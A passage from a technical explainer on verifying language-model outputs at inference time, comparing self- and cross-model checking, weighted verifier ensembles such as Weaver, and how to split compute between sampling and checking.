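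Training for reasoning widened the difference between the gains from self-verification and cross-family verification. After training, both the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 models gained less from checking their own answers and more from checking other families' answers. The training also raised their average accuracy as generators, by 35.4% for Qwen3 and 8.2% for Qwen2.5.

Reasoning models may gain less from a separate check because they already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. These counts are consistent with the small gains, but they don't show whether the built-in checks caught any mistakes. Self-checking may also explain why *Mind the Gap*, which tested older base models, found that gains grew with scale, while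 newer reasoning models show almost no gain.

### Why some wrong answers are hard to catch

Question difficulty and generator strength cause different kinds of verifier error. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters check one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning.

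The main effect of harder questions was that verifiers rejected more correct answers. Examples that Zhou and colleagues examined suggest that a verifier often solves the question itself and compares its answer with the one it is checking. Its own answer is more likely to be wrong on a hard question, and it then rejects a correct answer that disagrees. Checking this way is no easier than producing an answer, because the verifier has to produce one first.

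The main effect of a stronger generator was that verifiers accepted more of its wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32% of incorrect maths answers from Llama-3.1-8B but 83% of those from Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues compared generators only on questions that they all sometimes got wrong, so the stronger model's errors didn't simply come from harder questions. In their examples, weak models tended to contradict themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it.

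A rise in the false-accept rate from 32% to 83% removes most of the benefit of checking. If a generator is right half the time and a verifier accepts 95% of correct answers, a false-accept rate of 32% means that 75% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 25 points over the generator alone. At 83%, 53% of accepted answers are correct, a gain of 3 points. Lu and colleagues class Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, so choosing a verifier from another family doesn't guarantee that it will catch a strong generator's errors.

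A weaker generator can nearly catch up with a stronger one when both use the same verifier. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points without verification. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes than of the larger one's.

A stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty, where verification accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability to solve problems. On hard maths problems, verification accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. On hard logical-reasoning questions, verifiers did worse than guessing. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier helped little on very easy or very hard questions, or when the generator was strong. These models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues report that the main patterns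 also held for reasoning models. Longer reasoning did help, and it changed how well those models rejected wrong answers.

### Recognising facts

The advantage of checking a fact over producing it depends on how often the model has seen the fact in training. Real training data makes that hard to measure, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as cures for imaginary diseases. They trained eight open models, with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then asked the models to state each fact, confirm it, and reject a false version.

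Davidson and colleagues found that every model learned to check invented facts before it could state them. The models could do neither at first, and most could do both with enough training, so checking had an advantage only in between. The advantage reappeared when they then trained the models on unrelated facts, because the models lost the ability to state the invented facts faster than the ability to check them.

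OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash showed the same three stages on real facts from 2002 to 2024. Stock-index prices, which many sources report, reached the final stage for earlier years than basketball scores did. Winning lottery numbers, which few sources repeat, never fully reached it.

For basketball games around 2013, GPT 5.4 stated the score correctly 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of false ones. If it rejected its own wrong guesses at the same rate, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%. But the researchers supplied the false scores, and a model may be more likely to accept its own wrong guesses. The 87% is therefore an optimistic estimate, and the researchers did not test best-of-N.

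After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version and trained the models again, the models became better at generating the current answer than at verifying it. They stated only the new version but accepted both the old and the new as correct. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 had a milder form of this problem. They were less likely to reject a false claim about a song's chart position if the song had held that position a week earlier or later.

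Overall, more reasoning didn't make the models meaningfully better at stating facts or checking them. It made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false statements. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, refused most requests to state the more obscure facts, but it still judged whether they were true when asked.

### Combining many weak verifiers

When no single verifier is good enough, a system can combine several. Weighting them equally works poorly if some are much worse than others. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that their best verifier selected a correct answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than their worst. Their method, Weaver, gives more weight to reliable verifiers and needs very few labelled answers to identify them.

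In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct generated 100 candidates per question, and 33 open reward models and prompted language models scored each one. Weaver rescales each verifier's scores to between 0 and 1, then uses a threshold to turn each score into an accept or a reject. It chooses the thresholds using the correct answers to about 1% of the test questions, often just five to ten. It also uses these answers to estimate π, the share of candidates that are correct. Weaver drops verifiers that accept almost everything or almost nothing, unless nearly all the candidates are correct or nearly all are wrong.

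The main step estimates each verifier's true-accept rate τ and false-accept rate f without further labels. It assumes that among correct answers, and separately among wrong ones, the verifiers' verdicts are independent. Two verifiers then agree more often than chance only because both respond to whether the answer is correct. The covariance, which measures how far their verdicts move together, is

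cov(i, j) = π(1 − π)(τᵢ − fᵢ)(τⱼ − fⱼ)

Weaver fits all the verifiers at once, but three are enough to show how this works. Suppose half the candidates are correct, and the covariances are 0.12 for verifiers A and B, 0.04 for A and C, and 0.03 for B and C. Multiplying the two covariances that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.16. This equals 0.25(τ − f)², where τ is A's true-accept rate and f is its false-accept rate, so τ is 0.8 higher than f. If A accepts half of all candidates, τ is 0.9 and f is 0.1. If C also accepts half, the same calculation gives a τ of 0.6 and an f of 0.4 for C.

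The covariances would be the same if all three verifiers were worse than chance by the same amounts, because squaring removes the sign. Weaver therefore has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance, which is one reason to drop poor ones first.

To score a candidate, Weaver starts with the odds that an average candidate is correct. It multiplies them by τ/f for every verifier that accepts and by (1 − τ)/(1 − f) for every verifier that rejects. In the example, the odds are multiplied by 9 if A accepts and by two thirds if a verifier like C rejects. If A accepts a candidate and two verifiers like C reject it, the odds that it is correct are 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. A simple majority of the three would have rejected it. Weaver returns the candidate with the highest estimated chance of being correct.

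The next table gives Saad-Falcon and colleagues' results. The MMLU sets contain college-level and professional exam questions.

| Method | MATH-500 | GPQA | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unchecked answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Majority voting | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% |
| Equal average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% |
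| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% |

On average, Weaver's verification gain was 19.3 points and its selection gap was 4.2 points. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a single answer from o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025. With an 8-billion-parameter generator and only small verifiers, Weaver beat voting by 12.8 points but was still 27 points below coverage.

Weaver uses 3,300 verifier scores per question. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reduced the compute by training a single 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's scores, which kept about 98% of the accuracy. They mostly report a 99.97% reduction, but their figures of 35.35 exaFLOPs per question before and 1.01 after give 97%. They trained the small model on 80% of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, so a developer should expect to run the full set of verifiers first for a new kind of task.

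### Does Weaver's advantage hold up?

Iyengar's re-test supports Weaver's advantage on MATH-500, where the answers Weaver scored highest were right 86% to 93% of the time. On GPQA, its top-scoring answers were right only about 43% of the time, and a single language-model judge did better. The generator's single-answer accuracy on GPQA was 42.9% in Saad-Falcon and colleagues' data, so selecting answers by Weaver's score was almost no more accurate than taking a single answer.

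The re-test result is far below the original 72.1%, and tuning may explain some of the difference. In Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own tests, Weaver's accuracy on GPQA fell from 72.7% to 52.0% when it used a fixed threshold of 0.5, and to the same level when it kept all the verifiers. The original and the re-test also used different versions of the generator and different numbers of candidates. Until someone reproduces the higher figure, the gain on maths is much better supported than the gain on GPQA.

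The assumption that verifiers err independently is also doubtful. Iyengar found that a third of 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500 questions were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. When verifiers share mistakes, their verdicts agree more often, and Weaver can count that agreement as evidence of reliability.

Shared mistakes also limit the simpler method of taking a majority vote among several judges. On MATH-500, going from one judge call to nine raised acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%, and final accuracy barely changed. On GPQA, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. Weaver's score showed the opposite pattern, helping on maths but not on GPQA. A developer could use a small set of labelled questions to find out which method suits a task.

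### Which tasks favour checking?

Checking has the clearest advantage over producing an answer when a program can do the checking, as with sudoku, 3SAT, factoring and formal proofs. A program that applies the rules of sudoku makes no mistakes, while a language model reading the grid can miss a repeated digit. Unit tests also make software easier to check, to the extent that they cover the ways a program can fail.

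Checking also has an advantage on maths problems with a definite final answer, even when the verifier is a language model. Lu and colleagues found larger gains from verification on GSM8K, sudoku, 3SAT and AIME (a maths competition for high-school students) than on tests of common sense or specialist knowledge. They caution that some models may have seen similar AIME problems in training. Verification helps most when the generator is weak or of medium strength and the verifier solves problems in a different way. Extra verification compute is a poor choice when a strong reasoning model judges its own solutions with a simple prompt.

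A model can check a fact more easily than produce it only if it has seen the fact often enough to recognise it but not often enough to recall it. Developers usually can't tell which facts these are, and when a fact has changed recently, the check can be less reliable than the answer. Looking the fact up in a trusted source avoids relying on the model's memory for both the answer and the check. Specialist questions such as those in GPQA combine recall with reasoning, and there is mixed evidence on whether their answers are easier to check than to produce.

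Writing is the hardest case to assess. Davidson and colleagues note that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it, so choosing among drafts may help. But writing has no agreed correct answer, so developers can't measure a false-accept rate and have to rely on human preferences to find out whether the selected drafts are better.

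## With a fixed budget, how much should go to samples and how much to checks?

With a small budget, nearly all the compute should go to drawing samples and voting on them. Checks that a language model writes out become worthwhile at larger budgets, after extra votes have stopped helping, and they help most on hard problems. How large the budget must be depends mainly on how much compute a check uses and how accurate it is.

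Singhi and colleagues use a simple formula for the cost. If a system draws S solutions and checks each one V times, the cost is

C = S(1 + λV)

One unit of compute is the amount needed to write one solution, and λ is the length of a check divided by the length of a solution. A model with P parameters does about 2P arithmetic operations for every token it writes, so if the same model writes both solutions and checks, compute is proportional to the number of tokens. Majority voting needs no checks, so V = 0 and it uses S units of compute.

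The table shows six ways to split a budget of 96 units between samples and checks, for a question that the generator solves 10% of the time. Each check is as long as a solution (λ = 1). A single check accepts 70% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, and repeated checks make independent errors. The system accepts a solution if most of its checks accept it, then submits one of the accepted solutions at random. All these values are illustrative.

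| Checks per solution | Solutions | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | almost 100% | depends on the vote |
| 1 | 48 | 99% | 21% |
| 3 | 24 | 92% | 29% |
| 7 | 12 | 72% | 41% |
| 15 | 6 | 47% | 40% |
| 31 | 3 | 27% | 27% |

With one check per solution, the pool almost certainly contains a correct answer, but the checks are too unreliable to find it. With 31 checks per solution, their combined verdict is nearly perfect, but the budget covers only three solutions, and usually all of them are wrong. Between 7 and 15 checks per solution works best here. Longer checks leave room for fewer solutions. If a check is twice as long as a solution, the budget covers six solutions with seven checks each, instead of twelve.

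A vote over 96 solutions could do better or worse than any of these splits, depending on how widely the wrong answers are scattered.

### What written checks cost compared with voting

Earlier studies had compared voting and generative verifiers at the same number of solutions, without counting the compute used for checks. By that measure, a verifier that wrote 32 checks per solution matched voting while using a quarter as many solutions. But Singhi and colleagues allowed each check to be twice as long as a solution in this experiment, so one solution and its 32 checks took as much compute as 65 solutions. The verifier therefore needed about 16 times as much compute as voting to get the same result.

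Singhi and colleagues ran their main experiment on 128 problems from MATH, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both generator and verifier. To train the verifier, they showed GPT-4o the reference solutions to other MATH problems and had it check the Llama model's solutions. They kept only the checks that reached the right verdict and fine-tuned the Llama model on them. At test time, the verifier wrote out each check and ended it with yes or no. The system averaged the probability of "yes" over all the checks of a solution and returned the solution with the highest average. They tried up to 256 solutions per problem and up to 32 checks per solution.

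The verifier needed 8 times as much compute as voting to reach the same accuracy, and 128 times as much to beat the best voting result by 3.8%. The paper reports gains in percent, apparently meaning percentage points. The next table gives the same comparison for other models and tasks. In the "prompted" rows, the verifier is the generator with a different prompt and no extra training.

| Model and task | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain | Gain over voting |
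|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA | prompted | not given | 256× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | 256× | almost double |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, needed the smallest multiples, but each of its solutions and checks could be up to 32,768 tokens long. The test sets are also small. A gain of 3.8 points on 128 problems is about five problems, and a gain of 2.5 points on AIME, which has 30 problems a year, is less than one problem. The large multiples are better supported than the exact gains, because voting took less compute at low budgets in every row.

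Voting with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model stopped improving at about 128 solutions. With more solutions than that, a verifier can eventually overtake voting because it can still find correct answers that are too rare to win a vote. This is also why hard problems benefit most from a verifier. On the hardest of the five levels in MATH, the verifier solved up to 30% more problems than voting, in relative terms. On AIME 2024, which is harder than anything the verifier was trained on, its accuracy was almost double that of voting.

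The compute needed depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. The fine-tuned Llama verifier reached the same accuracy with up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt. In most settings the verifier needed at least 32 checks per solution to do well, which suggests that single checks were unreliable. A verifier that judged solutions reliably in two or three checks would overtake voting at a much smaller budget.

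### How to split a larger budget

Once a budget is large enough for checks to pay, it should grow both the number of solutions and the number of checks. Singhi and colleagues tried up to 128 of each with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, found the best split at each budget and fitted power laws:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

A budget ten times larger is then best spent on about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks per solution. When V is large, cost is roughly proportional to S × V, so the two exponents should add up to about 1, and they add up to 0.96.

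The exponents for solutions and checks were 0.75 and 0.32 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.69 and 0.43 for Llama-3.3-70B. The number of solutions grows faster than the number of checks in all three cases, but the rates differ enough that a developer shouldn't copy them to another model. With ten times the budget, a developer using the Qwen exponents would generate 5.6 times as many solutions instead of 3.7. The power laws also don't give the starting point, which has to be measured on the developer's own model and task.

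### Ten thousand checks per question

*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), a paper by a Google team, reached a much more favourable conclusion about checking by using far more compute for it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, wrote 200 responses to each question and checked each response 50 times. In each check, it rewrote the response as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, looked for errors and gave a verdict. A response's score was the share of its checks that found it correct.

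The model compared the three highest-scoring responses in pairs if their scores were within 5% of each other and their answers differed. It found where two responses diverged and judged which was right at that point, repeating each comparison 100 times. The response that won the most comparisons became the answer.

The next table gives the number of questions answered correctly. LiveBench is a benchmark with separate maths and reasoning sets. The last row gives the number of questions with at least one correct answer among the 200 responses.

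| Method | AIME 2024 (15) | MATH (500) | LiveBench Math (200) | LiveBench Reasoning (140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 1 | 426 | 104 | 63 |
| Vote over 200 | 4 | 460 | 118 | 75 |
| Vote over 1,000 | 3 | 460 | 120 | 73 |
| 200 responses, checked | 8 | 467 | 135 | 97 |
| At least one correct | 11 | 495 | 164 | 137 |

Checking beat voting on all four sets, and voting gained nothing from five times as many responses. For example, on one AIME problem, 124 of the 200 responses gave the answer 1, and only one gave the correct answer, 601. That response scored 98% on the checks, compared with 36% for the responses that answered 1 and 76% for the best-scoring wrong answer. Checking could therefore select the correct answer from a single response, while voting would select it only if it became the model's most common answer.

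These numbers come from single runs because the method used so much compute, and the AIME set has only 15 questions. The gain of seven questions on MATH is also small for the extra compute.

### More candidates made checking more accurate

Zhao and colleagues found that, with the number of checks fixed at 50, accuracy on questions with a correct candidate rose with the number of responses, even though a larger pool gives the verifier more wrong answers to reject. They left out questions that voting already answered correctly, and those where 50 responses would nearly always be all correct or all incorrect.

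They call this implicit scaling and attribute it to differences in quality among correct responses. Some reach the right answer but skip a step or make a harmless mistake, so a careful verifier may reject them. A larger pool is more likely to include a correct response with no flaws, which the verifier can easily recognise.

This is the opposite of overoptimisation, because the highest scores usually went to correct answers. That was true for this model and these questions, so the result doesn't show that every verifier improves with more candidates.

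The pairwise comparisons contributed a large part of the gain. Without them, checking solved 457 of the MATH problems, three fewer than voting. With them, it solved 467. On LiveBench Math, they raised the total from 125 to 135. Language models often miss an error when they read a solution from start to finish, but do better when told where to look. If two solutions reach different answers, at least one must be wrong, so the point where they diverge is a good place to look.

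Rewriting the response before judging it helped less. On 1,080 responses to MATH problems, the share of correct responses that were rejected fell from 16% to 14%, and the share of wrong responses that were accepted fell from 18% to 17%. On 120 responses to AIME questions, the first share fell from 11% to 7% and the second from 12% to 7%, but those responses came from only six questions.

### What the checks cost, and why both studies can be right

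A check on an AIME question took about 13,000 tokens, so 200 responses with 50 checks each took about 130 million. At about $5 per million tokens, that costs $650 per question. Zhao and colleagues cut the cost to about $200 by checking each response ten times first and dropping those with low scores. Using Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, for the checks brought the cost down to $12.

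Singhi and colleagues compare the two methods at each budget, whereas the Google study shows what checking can add at a very large one. If a check takes as much compute as a response, generating 200 responses and checking each one 50 times takes as much compute as 10,200 responses, or 51 times as much as a vote over the same 200. Singhi and colleagues also found that checking usually wins in that range. Voting had stopped improving long before that point, so checking was the best use of the extra compute.

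The studies also used different verifiers. Gemini compared responses with each other, which gave it information that the Llama and Qwen verifiers lacked because they were given one solution at a time. This may have lowered the budget at which checking overtakes voting, but neither study measured by how much.

Using Flash as the verifier brings the comparison closer to equal cost, because Zhao and colleagues estimate that this version costs about as much as a vote over 500 responses. It solved 7 AIME questions and 84 LiveBench reasoning questions, while a vote over 1,000 responses solved 3 and 73. Voting did slightly better on MATH (460 to 456) and LiveBench Math (120 to 119). Even a cheap verifier was therefore worth using on the first two sets, but not on the other two.

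A better generator can make repeated sampling and checking unnecessary. According to published scores, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, solved 7, 428, 131 and 95 of the same questions with a single answer each. These scores are close to those from 10,000 checks per question on every benchmark except MATH. Anyone budgeting for checks should therefore compare their cost with the price of a stronger model.

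### Scoring a solution without writing about it

A discriminative verifier uses much less compute than a generative one because it only reads a solution once and outputs a number. Reading is fast because the model processes all the solution's tokens in parallel, while a generative verifier has to write its reasoning one token at a time.

In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a discriminative verifier with 1.5 billion parameters. They collected solutions to 32,000 maths problems from ten reasoning models, kept the 11,420 problems with both right and wrong solutions, and trained the verifier to score the right ones higher. In the tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model from early 2025, generated the solutions. The verifier read only the final write-up of each solution, not the long reasoning before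 it.

Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute of generating them. Checking each solution once with Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, took about 55% more compute than generating them. On one GPU, generating 32 solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and checking each one twice with Heimdall took 57 minutes.

Scores this cheap are also less reliable, so choosing the top-scoring solution was often worse than voting. Combining scores with votes worked better. One way is to add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Another averages those scores and subtracts a penalty for answers that few solutions support:

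value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1)

Here N is the number of solutions in the pool and n is the number of them that give a particular answer. Suppose that 20 of 32 solutions give answer A with an average score of 0.5, eight give B with an average of 0.8, one gives C with a score of 0.95, and the other three give different answers with very low scores. Choosing the solution with the highest score gives C. A plain vote gives A, and so does a vote weighted by scores, where A totals 10 and B totals 6.4. The penalty lowers the average scores to 0.42 for A, 0.61 for B and 0.08 for C, so B wins.

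The next table gives accuracy with 32 solutions.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% | 51.9% | 62.1% | 56.9% |
| Majority vote | 83.4% | 66.6% | 67.0% | 63.5% |
| Highest score | 79.1% | 60.8% | 64.1% | 63.9% |
| Vote weighted by scores | 85.6% | 68.8% | 67.5% | 65.0% |
| Average score with penalty | 85.5% | 69.1% | 67.8% | 65.6% |

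Both combined methods beat voting on every set, including GPQA, although the verifier was trained only on maths. The gains are small, at 0.5 to 2.5 points, but the 2% of compute used for checking would generate less than one extra solution in a pool of 32, so a developer who already has such a verifier loses almost nothing by using it.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared these methods with Heimdall on AIME 2025 at equal total compute. When Heimdall checked each solution once, the low-compute verifier was better at every pool size up to 128. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, it overtook the low-compute verifier at slightly more compute than it takes to generate 32 solutions. This agrees with Singhi and colleagues' finding that written checks are worth using only at larger budgets.

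The paper's most striking result, a 15.3% advantage over Heimdall within 13.8 minutes, depends heavily on that time limit. According to the paper's timings, Heimdall's system could handle only about two solutions in that time, while the other system could generate and score 16. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall's system could handle four, the advantage fell to 2.8%. The timings also assume a single processor. With several, a developer could run many checks at once, which would reduce the difference in waiting time but not the difference in compute.

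### Checking only the most promising candidates

Some accurate checks, such as running a long test suite or asking an expert, take a lot of time or money. A system can use a quick score to decide which candidates to check this way. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out how to reach a verified correct answer with the fewest resources on average. Generating and scoring a candidate uses few resources, each accurate check uses many more, and the system stops when a candidate passes.

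If the chance that a candidate passes were known for every score, the best rule would be to check a candidate only when that chance exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold satisfies

(price of a check) × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × (price of a candidate)

where h is a candidate's chance of passing and E is the average over candidates. The left side is the benefit of having one more candidate to choose from, and the right side is its cost. The expected total cost is the price of a check divided by τ.

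For example, suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One candidate in ten has a high score and passes half the time, while the rest pass 2% of the time. The equation gives τ = 0.25, so the system should check only the high scorers. This takes an expected total of 40 units, compared with about 162 for checking every candidate. If generating a candidate took 100 units instead of 1, the threshold would drop below 2%, and the system should check every candidate.

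In practice these chances are unknown and differ from one question to the next. The algorithm in the paper therefore works in rounds, roughly doubling the compute it uses each time. In each round it draws more candidates, ranks all the unchecked ones by score and checks the best. Easy questions end in early rounds, so only hard ones use a lot of compute. Dughmi and colleagues prove that the algorithm's expected compute is at most 154 times the lowest possible, as long as candidates with higher scores are never less likely to pass. This bound is too loose for planning a budget, but it holds for both easy and hard questions.

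To solve the same problems as the algorithm, the most efficient fixed plan needed 2.9 times as much compute on HMMT maths problems and 5.5 times as much on LiveCodeBench programming problems. With the same average compute as the algorithm, the best fixed plan succeeded in only 74.4% of trials on HMMT and 88% on LiveCodeBench.

The experiments used the correct answers or hidden test suites as the expensive check, so that check never accepted a wrong answer. They also left out problems for which no sampled candidate was correct. The algorithm would never stop on those problems, so a real system needs a limit, and the savings would be smaller on a set that included them. The proof doesn't apply to reward models that give their highest scores to wrong answers.

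### Sending only doubtful answers to a strong check

Some systems have to decide whether to trust each answer as it arrives. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, study a system with a weak verifier, such as a reward model, and a strong one, such as a person. The system can accept each answer, reject it or send it to the strong verifier.

Two thresholds are provably enough if the weak verifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 70% of the answers it scores at 0.7 are correct. The system rejects answers below the lower threshold, accepts those above the upper one and sends the rest for a strong check.

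The thresholds depend on how bad mistakes are compared with running a strong check. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, accepting a wrong answer has a loss of 10 and rejecting a correct one has a loss of 4. An answer with score w then has an expected loss of 10(1 − w) if accepted and 4w if rejected. Accepting has the lowest expected loss above 0.9 and rejecting has the lowest below 0.25, so answers with scores in between should go to the strong verifier.

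Calibration alone doesn't make a weak verifier useful, because the savings come from scores near 0 and 1. If half of all answers are correct, a verifier that always outputs 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but in this example every answer would still go to a strong check.

Real verifiers are often poorly calibrated, and the questions can change over time. Kiyani and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that adjusts both thresholds as strong verdicts come in. It also sends a small random share of the confident cases for a strong check, because otherwise overconfidence in the weak verifier would go undetected. The algorithm keeps the false-accept rate and the share of correct answers rejected close to limits the developer chooses, without assumptions about the questions or the verifier. They report that on maths problems and puzzles it was nearly as reliable as giving every answer a strong check,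 while using significantly fewer strong checks.

When correct answers are rare, many accepted answers can be wrong even if the false-accept rate is low, so a developer has to set a much stricter limit on that rate for hard questions.

### When repeated judge calls help

Iyengar tested repeated judge calls, sending each call to one of eight judges picked at random. Taking the majority of nine calls instead of one helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500. The gain on GPQA grew with the number of candidates, from 1.2 points with 4 to 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

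A majority vote over many verifier calls amplifies the more common verdict. If 75% of calls accept a certain wrong answer, the vote accepts it almost every time, and if only 5% do, the vote almost never accepts it. The same happens to correct answers, so the effect on accuracy depends on whether voting changes acceptance rates more for correct answers or for wrong ones.

Let T₁ and F₁ be the true-accept and false-accept rates with one call, and Tₖ and Fₖ the rates with a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that the extra calls lower the precision that accuracy approaches in a large pool exactly when

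Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

On MATH-500, nine calls multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 1.05 and of correct ones by 1.03, so the condition barely held. On GPQA, they multiplied the acceptance of wrong answers by 0.75 and of correct ones by 1.07. The results differ because the judges share errors on MATH-500, and further calls only repeat them.

A higher false-accept rate doesn't always lower precision, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct. Of the wrong ones, 60% are each accepted in 75% of calls, and the rest in 5% of calls. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers on average, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. If 90% of the correct answers pass every call and the rest pass none, voting leaves the true-accept rate unchanged, and precision falls from 56% to 50%. If instead every correct answer passes 60% of calls, the vote accepts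 all of them, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

This section's opening example assumed independent errors, which makes repeated checks look better than they usually are. Before paying for nine calls, a developer can run a few judges on a small set of labelled answers and calculate the two ratios.

### Do fixed rules work?

The GPQA gains above were measured with a fixed number of candidates, so they don't account for the extra calls. Iyengar also compared fixed rules at equal budgets, counting a judge call the same as a candidate. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost, on average, compared with the best split in hindsight.

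| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Always one judge call | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | 1.69 | 3.84 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Plan based on a labelled pilot | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Even on GPQA, where extra verification calls help, nine calls per candidate did worse than one at small budgets because the budget then covered too few candidates. The best number of calls per candidate on GPQA changed with the budget.

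The third rule starts with one call at the smallest budget, then increases candidates and calls with exponents of 0.57 and 0.39. It did well with the judges but lost 12 points in another test on MATH, which used a simulated verifier and offered a choice of generators. The adapted rule always used the strongest generator, Llama-3-70B, and the smallest budgets were too small for even one sample from it, so the rule submitted no answer. The pilot-based plan instead drew three samples from the 8-billion-parameter model and solved 36% of the problems. Iyengar notes that this test isn't evidence against the claim by Singhi and colleagues, who studied how to split a budget for one given generator.

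The best choice of generator also depends on how providers charge. On CodeContests problems with their public tests, always using the strongest model was best when every model cost the same per token, but it lost about 0.9 points when price rose in proportion to model size. Choosing the model with the highest accuracy per unit of cost lost 3.3 to 4.7 points under every price scheme except equal prices.

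For coding agents, the right amount of filtering depends on the number of attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, filtering a single attempt does more harm than good. The pilot-based plan used no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Submitting the highest-scoring patch worked better still, beating the best filter by 4.4 points at 16 attempts.

The pilot-based plan needs correct labels for a sample of tasks, with 32 candidates for each task in most of these tests. It fits the success formula to those results, predicts the accuracy of each possible split and picks the split with the highest prediction. It works even when the predictions are several points off, because an error that affects every split equally doesn't change their order. In each of Iyengar's tests, at least one version of the plan came within 0.8 points of the best split, but it wasn't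 always the same version. On SWE-bench, a version that used the same verifier error rates for every issue fell 2.4 points short of the best split, while one that let the rates vary between issues fell 0.3 points short.

A system can also save compute by stopping a task at its first accepted candidate, since later ones are no more likely to be correct. In Iyengar's simulation on CodeContests, this used 5% to 25% less compute for about the same success rate. Spending the saved compute on unsolved tasks and choosing the generator again for each sample raised success by 0.56 points on average.

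All these allocation tests reuse samples that other researchers had published, mostly from Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma models of 2024, and a 32-billion-parameter coding agent from 2025. The best splits for current models may be quite different, since both their solve rates and their verifiers' errors have changed. A developer's own pilot can also mislead if it uses older systems. Iyengar predicted the coverage of a pool of 175 coding systems from small pilots of the oldest ones, and every forecasting method gave far too low an estimate because the later systems were much stronger.

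## Does checking each step beat checking the finished answer?

Checking each step can beat checking the finished answer, especially on hard maths problems, but the advantage depends on accurate step labels and on not discarding good attempts too early. A process verifier scores every step, so it can show where a solution goes wrong. It can also score unfinished solutions, which lets a system save compute by stopping attempts that have already failed.

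In theory, checking each step can greatly reduce the number of symbols a model has to generate. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a generator that must write a row of zeros but picks 0 or 1 at random each time. For a row of ten, a system that can check only complete rows needs 1,024 attempts on average, or 10,240 symbols. With a perfect process verifier that rejects each wrong symbol as it appears, the generator needs an average of two tries per position, or 20 symbols. For a row of twenty, the averages are about 21 million symbols when checking only complete rows and 40 when checking each symbol.

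A perfect process verifier determines whether a partial answer can still become a correct one. For some tasks, this is as hard as solving the task. Suppose the goal is to pick numbers from a list that add up to a target. A finished selection is easy to check by adding it up, but no known method can quickly determine, for every such puzzle, whether a partial selection can still reach the target. Real process verifiers only estimate whether a partial answer can still become correct, and they make mistakes.

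### Where the step labels come from

A process verifier is usually a language model fine-tuned to predict a label at the end of each step. The labels can come from people or from a second model.

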